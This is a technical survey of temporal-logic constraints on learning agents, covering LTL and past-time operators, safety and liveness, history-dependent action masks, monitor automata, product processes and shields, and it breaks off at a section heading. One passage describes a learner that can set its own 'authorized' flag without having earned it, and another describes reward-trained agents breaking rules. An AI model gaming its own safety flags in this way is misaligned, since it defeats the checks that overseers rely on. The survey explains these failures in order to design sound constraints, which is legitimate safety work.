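# Temporal-Logic Constraints on the Actions of Learning Agents

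## Learning agents, traces and the language of temporal logic

A temporal-logic constraint on a learning agent is a formal rule about the order and timing of events that limits which actions the agent may take. An example is "Never read a record unless the user has logged in since the last logout." Under this rule, whether the agent may read a record depends on what happened earlier. Temporal logic is a notation precise enough for a program to check such a rule. Researchers developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Since 2025 they have applied the same kind of rule to language-model agents that call software tools.

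### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning an agent and its environment take turns. At each time step the agent observes the current state, which is the description of the present situation on which it bases its decision, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many repetitions the agent settles on a policy: a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

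R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action, and a reward function gives the payoff. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, notes that the transition probabilities and rewards are typically hidden from the agent, so it has to learn by trying things. The paper also relies on the classical result that an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. An ordinary reinforcement learner therefore needs no memory,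 and it does not keep the information that a rule about past events depends on.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with a delivery drone on a grid. The states are the cells, and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind from the southwest makes the outcome uncertain. If the drone chooses north in a certain cell near a building, it moves north with probability p and drifts diagonally into the building with probability 1 − p.

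Suppose, for example, that p and γ are both 0.9, a delivery earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns a reward, and a crash ends the flight. A short route takes the risky step once and delivers at step 3, for an expected return of 0.9 × 0.9³ × 10, or about 6.6. A detour with no risk delivers at step 5, for a return of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. An agent that has learned this task perfectly will therefore take the short route and crash on one flight in ten.

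That harm occurs after training, and it can happen without any mistake by the agent. A penalty for crashing would change the total rewards, but Könighofer and colleagues caution that even an agent making the best decisions its knowledge allows is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. Harm during training occurs because the agent has to explore, that is, to take actions whose consequences it does not yet know. The drone learns about the wind beside the building by flying there. In a simulator this does no harm, but Varricchione and colleagues are concerned with agents that must learn in the real environment, such as autonomous cars and controllers of chemical processes, where unrestricted exploration can end in catastrophe. For this reason, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, defined safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy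 while satisfying a temporal-logic safety rule during both learning and execution.

### Traces, propositions and labels

A trace, or history, is the sequence of states and actions up to now. A drone's state may include its position, battery charge and a stream of sensor readings, but a rule usually depends on only a few yes-or-no facts about a moment, such as "over a building" or "valve open". Formulas are built from these facts, which are called propositions.

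Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, define the labelling function as a map L : S → 2^AP from states to sets of propositions, where AP is the set of all propositions and 2^AP is the set of its subsets. L(s) contains exactly the propositions true in state s. Applied step by step, L turns a run of states s₀s₁s₂… into a sequence of labels L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, called a trace. The truth of a formula depends only on the labels, so no rule can distinguish situations that differ only in ways no proposition captures. A rule about actions also needs the actions in the trace, so Alshiekh and colleagues pair what the agent observes with what it does at every step.

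Take a software assistant in a clinic, with three propositions: *login*, *read* and *logout*, each true at a step when that event occurs. Here is a trace of five steps, numbered 0 to 4:

{login}, {read}, {logout}, { }, {read}

Nothing relevant happens at step 3. At step 4 the assistant reads a record although nobody has logged in again.

### Operators that look forward

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from ordinary logic, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". A formula with only these describes a single moment. LTL adds operators that move along the trace:

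- Next. X φ holds at a step if φ holds at the following step. "If the user logs out now, the assistant does not read at the next step" is logout → X ¬read.
- Always. G φ holds if φ holds now and at every later step. "The assistant never reads a record in the same step as a logout" is G ¬(read ∧ logout).
- Eventually. F φ holds if φ holds now or at some later step. "The user logs out sooner or later" is F logout.
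- Until. φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before that. "The assistant reads nothing until somebody logs in, and somebody does log in" is ¬read U login.

Many papers write ○, □ and ◇ for X, G and F. At step i, φ U ψ is true if there is a step k ≥ i at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k. "Eventually φ" (F φ) can then be defined as true U φ, and "always φ" (G φ) as ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ is true at every step from i onward.

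Most useful formulas nest one operator inside another. Alshiekh and colleagues build an example, G(r ∨ X g), from its parts. The formula r is true at a step if r is in that step's label, and X g is true if g is in the next step's label. The disjunction is true if at least one of them is true, and G requires this at every step of the trace. The whole formula therefore means that whenever r is false, g must be true at the next step.

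LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, which suits a controller meant to run forever, but an agent's history so far is finite. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, sets out the finite version, in which the step k that "until" needs must lie within the trace and X φ is false at the last step for any φ. X φ and X ¬φ are therefore both false at the last step, so "not next φ" and "next not φ" no longer mean the same thing.

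For example, the rule that every reading is eventually followed by a logout, G(read → F logout), is false on the clinic trace. The part inside G has to hold at each of the five steps. Steps 0, 2 and 3 contain no reading, so the implication is true there by default. It is also true at step 1, where there is a reading, because a logout comes at step 2. It is false at step 4, because there is a reading and the trace ends without another logout.

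### Operators that look back

Past-time formulas (PPLTL, for "pure-past linear temporal logic") use two mirror-image operators. De Giacomo and colleagues give the truth conditions:

- Previously. ⊖φ is true at step i if i ≥ 1 and φ is true at step i − 1. At step 0 it is false, since there is no earlier step.
- Since. φ S ψ is true at step i if there is a step k, with 0 ≤ k ≤ i, at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step j with k < j ≤ i.

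The formula φ S ψ means that ψ held at some step, possibly the current one, and φ has held at every step since. "Once φ" is short for true S φ, and "historically φ" is short for not (once (not φ)), which means that φ has held at every step so far. The verdict of a past-time formula on a trace is its truth value at the latest step.

The rule from the opening paragraph becomes read → (¬logout S login). When the assistant reads at step 1, the formula is true because there was a login at step 0 and there is no logout at step 1. When it reads again at step 4, the only login is still the one at step 0, so "since" requires that there be no logout at steps 1 to 4. There is a logout at step 2, so the formula is false at step 4. The table shows both calculations.

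| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions true | login | read | logout | none | read |
| F logout | true | true | true | false | false |
| read → F logout | true | true | true | true | false |
| ¬logout S login | true | true | false | false | false |
| read → (¬logout S login) | true | true | true | true | false |

Some rules are much more natural to state in the past tense. De Giacomo and colleagues use the example "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand", which is historically(takeBus → ⊖(¬takeBus S buyTicket)). The ⊖ puts the purchase at an earlier step than the ride, and the S ("since") ensures that no other ride has already used that ticket. The future-tense version needs two clauses and an extra operator. On finite traces, past-time and future-time formulas can express the same properties, but the best known translation from past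 to future can make a formula triple-exponentially longer, so the choice of tense matters in practice.

### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

Both rules in the table fail at step 4. Adding a sixth step with a logout would make G(read → F logout) true, but no later step can make the other rule true, because a read has already occurred without an earlier login.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness properties exact in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing". If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can put it right. Their examples include first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a request ahead of an earlier one that is still waiting. A liveness property prescribes a "good thing", and any finite beginning of a behaviour can be continued in a way that satisfies the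 property. Program termination is a liveness property, and so is the rule that every reading is eventually followed by a logout.

Kupferman and Vardi's *Model Checking of Safety Properties* uses an equivalent definition of safety based on bad prefixes. A finite trace is a bad prefix for a property if every infinite trace that begins with it violates the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. In their example, "every message received was previously sent", any finite trace in which a message arrives without having been sent is a bad prefix. The five-step clinic trace is a bad prefix for G(read → (¬logout S login)) but not for G(read → F logout), which has no bad prefixes.

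"Every continuation" here means every sequence of labels that could be written down, including physically impossible ones. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss a car that has to brake long before it reaches a cliff. At full speed a metre from the edge, the car has not yet produced a bad prefix for "never go over the cliff", because a safe label could still come next in a written sequence. Recognizing that the fall is already unavoidable requires a model of how cars move as well as a formula. Supplying that model is part of the job of a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

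Many properties combine safety and liveness. For example, the "until" formula ¬read U login requires that no reading comes before the first login, which is a safety property, and that a login eventually comes, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Könighofer and colleagues correctly classify "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as safety, since a drone that hasn't arrived after 30 minutes has already violated the requirement.

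Most work on constraining agents is limited to safety properties, because a component that blocks actions must decide at a particular step, and there is no step at which a liveness property has already been violated. Liveness can also conflict with maximizing reward. Wen and colleagues describe a two-state game in which every move made in the first state gives a reward of 10, moves in the second give nothing, and the agent must eventually visit the second. Leaving the first state one step later always increases the total reward, but never leaving breaks the rule, so no finite-memory strategy is optimal.

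Kupferman and Vardi note that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli had defined safety formulas as those of the form G φ, where φ is a past-time formula, and that this definition is equivalent to the one based on bad prefixes. Any safety rule in LTL can therefore be written as a condition on the past that is checked at each step. This is convenient for an agent about to act, because it can check the condition against its history without knowing the future.

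### Origins

Temporal logic came into computing as a way to verify programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli sought a notion of correctness for programs such as operating systems, which normally don't halt and so can't be judged by their final output. He proposed conditions like "the system eventually grants every request", adapting an existing tense logic but leaving out its past operators because he found the future ones adequate for his purpose. For decades, temporal logic was mainly used to check designs before they were run. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues turned to hardware designs too complex to verify in full. They attached a small shield that watches the design's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same step, changing as little as possible. One of their test rules required the lights on both roads at a crossing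 to be red before green could pass from one road to the other. The same year, Wen and colleagues combined temporal logic with reinforcement learning by first computing a strategy that leaves open many ways to satisfy a formula, then letting a learner find the most rewarding of them. Other combinations soon followed, including two cited in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019): a 2016 version of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, for signal temporal logic, and a 2017 paper by Li, Vasile and Belta on temporal-logic rewards. Also in 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the shield's original inventors, put a shield into the learning loop itself, and they published the work at the AAAI conference in 2018. They objected that the method of Wen and colleagues could not handle complex tasks because it did not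 work with function approximation, which uses neural networks and similar estimators in place of a table of states.

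## What a rule about the current state cannot express

The simplest way to constrain an agent is to list the actions it may take in each state. This list is called an action mask. If the mask depends only on the current state, the constraint is state-only, or "Markovian" in the papers. Varricchione and colleagues note that most methods with provable safety are of this kind. A state-only mask is enough for the delivery drone, because it can forbid "north" in the one cell where the wind can push the drone into the building. No state-only mask can work for the clinic assistant.

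### Two histories, one state

Let h and h′ be two possible histories that end in the same state s, and suppose that a rule permits action a after h but forbids it after h′. A mask that depends only on the current state must treat both cases alike. If it permits a, the agent can break the rule after h′, and if it forbids a, the agent loses an action that was allowed after h. Randomizing doesn't help, because an agent that takes a in state s with positive probability takes it after h′ with the same probability.

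Conversely, if no such pair of histories exists, a state-only mask can enforce the rule perfectly. For each state s and action a, the rule then either permits a after every history ending in s or forbids it after all of them, so the mask can do the same in s. A constraint is therefore history-dependent, or non-Markovian, exactly when at least one such pair exists.

A rule needs memory only if two histories that it treats differently can both occur and end in the same state. Varricchione and colleagues use a boat race as one of their test environments, in which the agent should sail clockwise round a track with four checkpoints. Their mask permits a move west only if the last checkpoint was the south or the east one, and they write this with "since". But a boat under this mask only ever travels clockwise, so once it is under way its position determines which checkpoint it passed last, and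 a mask on positions alone could impose the same restriction. Their other example does need memory. A robot serves food and drinks to four guests, at most one of each per guest, and its state doesn't include whom it has already served. When the robot stands beside a guest, holding a bag of chips, its state is the same whether or not that guest has already eaten.

### What one bit is worth

Suppose an agent comes across one record per episode and earns a reward of 10 for reading it. In half of all episodes, somebody authorized the reading earlier, but the current state does not include this information. The agent maximizes its reward, so it reads the record whenever the mask allows it.

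| Constraint | Average reward | Episodes in violation |
|---|---|---|
| State-only mask that forbids reading | 0 | 0% |
| State-only mask that permits reading | 10 | 50% |
| Mask with one bit, set when authorization arrives | 5 | 0% |

The agent's average reward is 10 under the permissive mask and 5 under the mask with memory, but the extra 5 comes entirely from violations. An agent that chose its actions by coin toss under the permissive mask would also average 5, but it would break the rule in a quarter of episodes.

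If the action is authorized in a share q of episodes, the ban gives up 10q per episode on average, and the permissive mask allows violations in a share 1 − q. At q = 0.99, the ban gives up 9.9 per episode to prevent a violation in one episode out of a hundred. Operators will probably soon turn off a rule that gives up so much.

### How far back a rule reaches

Some rules need no memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below 1 litre, which they call an invariance property. This rule can be checked from the current level alone. Other rules depend on a fixed window of the past. If an agent may spend no more than two consecutive steps in a cell, it has to know whether it was already there one step ago. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, so a controller has to know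 how long the valve has been open, up to three seconds.

The clinic rule has no such window, because the last login may be any number of steps back. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) includes another rule without one, which allows a robot to enter a restricted area only after acquiring permission.

A common way to give a learner some memory is to stack the last k observations and treat the stack as the state. This works for window rules if k is large enough, but it fails for the clinic rule at every k. If one history ends with a login followed by k steps in which nothing happens, and another ends with a logout followed by k such steps, both stacks hold k empty observations. Yet the rule permits a reading after the first history and forbids it after the second. With a larger k, the user only has to be idle for longer before the stack fails to distinguish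 the two cases.

*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an environment where this kind of forgetting reduces the agent's reward. The agent has to reach a cookie, but an invisible force pulls the agent down, so nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. A button elsewhere turns the force off. The agent can't see whether the force is on, and a buffer of the last k observations loses the button press after k steps. A single bit recording the button's state is enough for optimal behaviour.

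A rule that reaches further back does not necessarily need more memory. The clinic rule reaches back without limit but needs only one bit, which records whether there is a login that no logout has cancelled. A window rule can need far more. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) describes a reward for making q true exactly n steps after p was true, where the available action makes q true at an unpredictable moment within the next n steps. To decide when to act, the agent may have to know at which of the last n steps p held. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, which is over a million for n = 20.

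| Rule | Reach into the past | Memory that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| The water level never falls below 1 litre | none | none |
| No more than two consecutive steps in a cell | one step | one bit |
| An opened valve stays open for three seconds | three seconds | a counter up to three |
| q only if p was true exactly n steps ago | n steps | n bits |
| No reading without a login since the last logout | unlimited | one bit |
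| At most one snack and one drink for each of four guests | unlimited | eight bits |

### Rewards have the same blind spot

Replacing the mask with a reward does not solve the problem if the reward also depends only on the current state and action. In the authorization example, such a reward assigns a single number r to reading. If r is positive, the best policy always reads, if r is negative, it never reads, and if r is zero, all policies tie. No value of r therefore makes "read only when authorized" the single best policy.

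Every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't use memory, so no Markov reward can capture a task that requires memory to do well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can collect one unit of either of two goods at each step and should maximize the smaller of its two totals. The good it should collect next depends on what it has collected so far.

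*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that no memoryless reward can express the task of visiting a petrol station exactly once, which is easy to write in temporal logic. The paper measures success by the long-run average reward per step. A car starts at a place where it can wait or drive to the station, and from the station it can drive back. If the car makes one trip and then waits forever, its average equals the reward for one step of waiting, because a single trip doesn't change an infinite average. A car that never goes has the same average. Any memoryless reward that makes the first car optimal therefore makes the second optimal too, although the second fails the task. Discounting would not solve the problem, because a policy without memory can't drive off the first time and reliably stay put the second. A reward with a small memory can express the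 task by tracking whether the car has made no visits, one, or more than one. The paper proves that finite memory is enough for every objective in LTL.

The best-known related result is about rewards rather than rules. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, it proves that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that use the same action everywhere are also optimal, even though the task excludes them. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on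 a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

Every acceptable policy in these two examples ignores the past, so the theorem differs from the two-histories argument. Here the difficulty is that the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another. This difficulty disappears if the designer needs only one acceptable policy, since Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic, state-only policy optimal, such as "always move west". But a constraint is supposed to allow all safe behaviour and let the agent find the most rewarding part of it, so the case with a whole set of acceptable policies is the relevant one.

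Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly all the settings they tested. For each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether each set had a matching reward. Their test compares each good policy with the policies that differ from it by one action, and either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, but assumes a finite environment that the designer knows completely.

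### Putting the missing fact into the state

People who build reinforcement learning environments may object that adding an "authorized" field to the state solves the problem. The two histories would then end in different states, so a state-only mask could distinguish them.

This objection is correct. Whether a rule depends on history is determined by both the rule and the chosen state, and with a rich enough state, any of the rules above depends only on the current state. Brafman and colleagues call the enlarged process a well-known idea. A monitor applies it systematically, as a small machine that reads the trace and keeps just enough memory to evaluate a formula. Memory is still needed, and the practical questions are who adds the facts to the state, how many there are, and how difficult learning becomes once they are included.

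People can add the facts to the state by hand, which should be easy for a login flag. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued that handcrafting a state with the right amount of history is often difficult. They instead wrote the desired behaviour as temporal formulas and gave an algorithm that builds the enlarged process from those formulas.

The agent could also keep its own record. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this in the cookie environment by giving the agent one bit and actions for writing to it. Neither of the two standard learning algorithms they tested could use the bit consistently. Part of the trouble is that the agent can record things that haven't happened. For example, it can record that the force is off before it has touched the button, which moves it into a state with a high expected reward that it hasn't earned. Toro Icarte and colleagues got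 better results with a memory into which the agent could only copy observations that had really occurred. This is a strong reason to let something other than the learner set the bit in a safety rule, because an agent that earns 10 per reading and maintains its own "authorized" flag has an obvious incentive to set it.

A third option is to infer from data what the environment remembers. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that this can fail however much data there is. They compare two models of a corridor. In one, running to the end reveals a cue that appeared at the start, while in the other, running gives a random result. Waiting gives a random result in both. If the data come from a policy that always waits, they are equally probable under both models and can't favor either one, even though the policy visits both hidden memory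 states. In a more practical example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner's records can never show whether lateness carries over into the next period, though one shipment sent straight after a late one would begin to test it. Logs from cautious operators will often have this gap, because these operators avoid the actions that would provide the missing information.

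Keeping the full history requires the most memory. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the number of reachable histories can grow exponentially with episode length, so even writing down a policy over full histories may be infeasible. With two possible events per step, 30 steps give about a billion histories. Tracking a formula requires far less memory. In the 1997 construction of Bacchus and colleagues, the number of added yes-or-no facts is at most the number of temporal operators in the formulas. The clinic rule has one operator, "since", and needs one fact.

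Even so, each added fact can double the number of states. The party robot has to remember eight facts, one about food and one about drink for each guest, so each state can have up to 2⁸ = 256 versions. Its 25 grid positions become up to 6,400 combinations, before counting what it is carrying. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state needs experience in every state it reaches, while a neural network gets eight more inputs, which is much less of a burden. Varricchione and colleagues state more generally that the overhead of their masks is linear in the number of features and exponential in the number of states.

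Some of the added history may not matter. Bacchus and colleagues mention a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather the trip may be too risky to attempt, and then the best policy does not depend on when the order was placed. Certain planning algorithms detect this as they run and ignore the extra facts in those states.

### Seeing the history and being bound by it

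The agent and the constraint can each have memory, which serves a different purpose in each. A recurrent neural network carries information forward from earlier steps, and a language-model agent often has the earlier part of the session in its input. Such an agent can follow the clinic rule, but nothing forces it to. If training rewards reading and doesn't penalize violations, the agent will learn to read even when doing so breaks the rule.

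The reverse combination is also possible, because in the scheme of Varricchione and colleagues the mask can use features that the agent doesn't use for learning. A mask with one bit of memory will stop an agent with no memory from reading without authorization. The rule holds whether or not the agent can see the bit, but the agent may earn less reward if it can't. Suppose that, in the authorization example, walking to the records room reduces the agent's reward by 6, and that the mask permits or forbids the reading only once the agent is there. If the agent can't see the bit, going every time earns 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 on average, so its best policy is to stay away and earn 0. If it can see the bit, it goes only when authorized and averages 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2.

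For this reason, the usual design makes the mask depend on the monitor's memory and includes that memory in the state the agent learns from. An ordinary learning algorithm with no memory of its own can then find the best policy the rule allows. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also pairs the state with the monitor's memory to limit the probability of a violation, because a policy that depends only on the original state may exceed the limit or get less reward than it could.

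## Turning a formula into a running monitor

How to build a monitor depends on whether the formula refers to the future or the past. A future-time safety formula becomes an automaton that recognizes bad prefixes. For a past-time formula, it is enough to store the truth values of its subformulas at the previous step.

### From a safety formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set Q of states, including a starting state q₀, and a transition function Δ that gives the next state for each current state and label. The DFA reads a trace label by label and accepts it if the last state reached is in the set F of accepting states. Goodall and Belardinelli use a DFA that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a rule, so the agent has broken the rule once the DFA reaches a state in F.

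Take the rule that an agent on a grid may spend no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb, or G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ X X bomb). A trace is a bad prefix if it contains three bomb steps in a row, so the automaton has to count the current run of bomb steps:

| Automaton state | Meaning | After a step on a bomb | After a clear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | the last step, if any, was clear | 1 | 0 |
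| 1 | one bomb step in a row | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | two bomb steps in a row | V | 0 |
| V (accepting) | the agent has broken the rule | V | V |

On the trace *bomb, bomb, clear, bomb, bomb, bomb*, the automaton moves through states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and V. It then stays in V because no continuation of a bad prefix can satisfy the formula.

A person can write this table by hand, but a program needs a general procedure. Rozier and Vardi (2012), in *Deterministic Compilation of Temporal Safety Properties in Explicit State Model Checking*, describe one, which works as follows for the bomb rule:

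1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and may have several possible next states for the same label. It accepts a trace if some sequence of choices visits an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough here. In A nothing is owed, in B the next step must be clear, and in C the step after the next must be clear. A clear step leads from A back to A, and a bomb step leads from A to either B or C. From B, a clear step leads to A and a bomb step leads nowhere. From C, both kinds of step lead to B.
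2. Delete every state from which the automaton can't accept any trace. In this example there are none.
3. Make all remaining states accepting and run the automaton on finite traces. It now rejects exactly the bad prefixes.
4. Remove the choices by tracking the set of all states the automaton could be in. This is the subset construction. It starts with {A}, and three bomb steps lead to {B, C}, then {B}, then the empty set. A clear step leads from {B, C} to {A, B}, which behaves exactly like {A} from then on, so a minimization program merges the two.
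5. Swap accepting and rejecting states, so that only the empty set accepts.

The result is the four-state table, with the empty set as V. Step 3 is valid only for safety formulas. For "the user eventually logs out", every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the formula, so the automaton would never reject a trace.

Software routinely turns formulas into monitors. Spot, a library for translating LTL, compiles "never yellow right after red" into a deterministic monitor with two states. The monitor has no state for violations, so if yellow follows red, it has no transition to take. Spot can also check whether a formula is a safety formula.

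An automaton used for blocking has to recognize a bad prefix at the earliest possible step. Kupferman and Vardi illustrate the difficulty with G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). A trace is certain to violate this formula as soon as p is false, because q can't be both true and false at the next step. They also describe smaller automata that catch every violating trace but may do so later. That is good enough for checking a design, where a violation at any point reveals the fault, but too late for a component that has to stop the action that makes p false.

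### Updating a past-time formula

The Büchi automaton needed nondeterministic choices because X refers to steps that have not happened yet. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) explains that the truth of a past-time formula at any step depends only on what has already happened, so such formulas translate directly into deterministic automata.

A monitor can compute the truth of a "since" formula by looking back one step. φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous step. Similarly, ⊖φ is true now if φ was true at the previous step. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turned this into a program generator, as part of a NASA project for testing software while it runs. The generated program goes through the subformulas from smallest to largest, computing each one from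 the current values of its parts and the values stored at the previous step. The value of the whole formula is the verdict, and the current values then replace the stored ones.

Here is the update for the clinic rule, read → (¬logout S login), on a new trace. The stored value is false before the trace begins.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions true | login | read | none | logout | read | login, read |
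| Stored value of ¬logout S login | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| login now | true | false | false | false | false | true |
| ¬logout now | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| New value of ¬logout S login | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| read → (¬logout S login) | true | true | true | true | false | true |

Nothing happens at step 2, so the stored value stays true. The logout at step 3 makes it false, so the reading at step 4 breaks the rule. At step 5 the login and the reading happen together, which the formula permits because "since" includes the current step. A designer who wants the login to come at an earlier step has to write read → ⊖(¬logout S login).

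Havelund and Roşu's program keeps a current and a previous value for each subformula. The clinic rule has six subformulas, so this takes 12 bits, although the only previous value the program uses is that of the "since" formula. The memory it needs and the work it does at each step grow with the length of the formula but don't depend on the length of the trace.

The verdict at step 5 is true again even though the agent broke the rule at step 4. To keep a permanent record, the monitor needs one more bit that stays set after the first violation. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* uses such an error bit for "always". If a blocker prevents the reading at step 4, there is no violation to record.

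The first step has no previous step, so the value of ⊖φ there must be set by convention. De Giacomo and colleagues make it false. Havelund and Roşu give it the value that φ has at the first step, because a monitor may be attached to a program that is already running, and their best guess is that nothing was changing before. The choice can affect safety, so designers should check what their rule permits at the first step. If a read and a login both occur at that step, they violate read → ⊖login under the first convention but satisfy it under the second. For read → ¬⊖locked, the first convention is more lenient, since it lets the agent read at the first step even if the record is locked.

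### The product process

The agent can take the monitor's memory into account if each state of the environment is paired with a state of the monitor. In Goodall and Belardinelli's definition, the product process has the state set S × Q and keeps the actions and rewards of the original MDP. Its transition probabilities are

P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

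The environment moves as before, and the monitor then reads the label of the new state. The process starts in (s₀, Δ(q₀, L(s₀))) because the monitor also reads the label of the initial state. If the rule involves actions, Δ must also take the action as input.

The product process is itself an MDP. The probabilities for s′ depend only on s and a, and q′ depends only on q and s′, so the current pair and action determine the probabilities for the next pair. Whether the agent has broken the rule depends only on q, so the history-dependent rule "never produce a bad prefix" becomes the state-only rule "never enter a pair whose q is in F".

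Suppose there is one bomb cell and one clear cell. On the bomb cell, "stay" always succeeds, while "leave" fails one time in ten and the agent remains there.

| Pair | Result of "leave" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| (bomb, 1) | (clear, 0) with probability 0.9, (bomb, 2) with 0.1 | (bomb, 2) |
| (bomb, 2) | (clear, 0) with probability 0.9, (bomb, V) with 0.1 | (bomb, V) |

In the original process both rows are the same state, so a policy without memory must treat them alike. In the product, the policy can stay once and then try to leave, which breaks the rule on one visit in ten. If it tries to leave immediately and keeps trying, it breaks the rule on one visit in a hundred. Forbidding "stay" in (bomb, 2) is an ordinary state-only mask in the product. That mask alone doesn't guarantee safety, since "leave" can fail too. A shield computes how early to intervene.

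Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can run unmodified on the product by treating the pair as the state. By the classical result about MDPs, some optimal policy depends only on the current pair. For past-time rules, Varricchione and colleagues pair s with the set of subformulas that are currently true. The previous set and the new propositions determine the next set, so the same argument applies.

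A tabular learner can avoid part of the extra learning that the monitor's states require, because the monitor's transitions are known in advance. When the agent moves from s to s′, the learner can work out where the monitor would have gone from every monitor state q and update its estimates for all of those pairs. With a 22-state automaton, one real move gives 22 updates. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this reuse, known as counterfactual experience, on a grid of 225 cells. Without it, the model-free version of their method converged slowly and broke the rule more often.

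### How large the monitor gets

The Büchi automaton for an LTL safety formula of length n can need exponentially many states in n, because it may have to distinguish every combination of obligations about the future. The subset construction can then turn m states into 2^m sets. Together, these two steps give the doubly exponential bound that Kupferman and Vardi prove, 2^(2^O(n)). If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the bound is about 4 billion states for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

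The subformulas of a past-time formula have at most 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, where n is the number of subformulas. For n = 10, that is 1,024 combinations, but a learner that receives the truth values directly as inputs needs only ten more yes-or-no features. This is what Varricchione and colleagues mean when they call the overhead exponential in states but linear in features. Comparisons with future-time formulas assume equal length, however, and a rule that is short in one tense may be long in the other.

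These bounds say little about a typical rule. The bomb formula has seven distinct subformulas, and putting n = 7 into the doubly exponential bound gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ states. Its automaton has four. Rozier and Vardi report that earlier work on monitoring running programs rarely met the double blow-up. The deterministic automata were often even smaller than the nondeterministic ones, because efficient algorithms exist for minimizing them. The automata in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments are also small:

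| Rule | Environment states | Automaton states | Pairs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A streaming buffer never runs empty | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Pacman never meets the ghost | 8,124 | 2 | 16,248 |
| After reaching a cell marked B, stay there one more step | 225 | 4 | 900 |
| After reaching a B cell, get to an M cell and stay two steps, all within ten steps | 225 | 22 | 4,950 |

The number of pairs is an upper limit. In the example with one bomb cell and one clear cell, only five of the eight pairs can occur. The monitor can't be in state 1 or 2 just after the agent steps on the clear cell, or in state 0 just after the agent steps on the bomb.

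With realistic rules, size is more likely to become a problem when there are many of them. Ten rules with four automaton states each can have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states. Merging them into one automaton is usually unnecessary. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, notes that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together. Recording the monitors' current states takes only two bits per rule, or 20 bits here.

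### Which rules blocking can enforce

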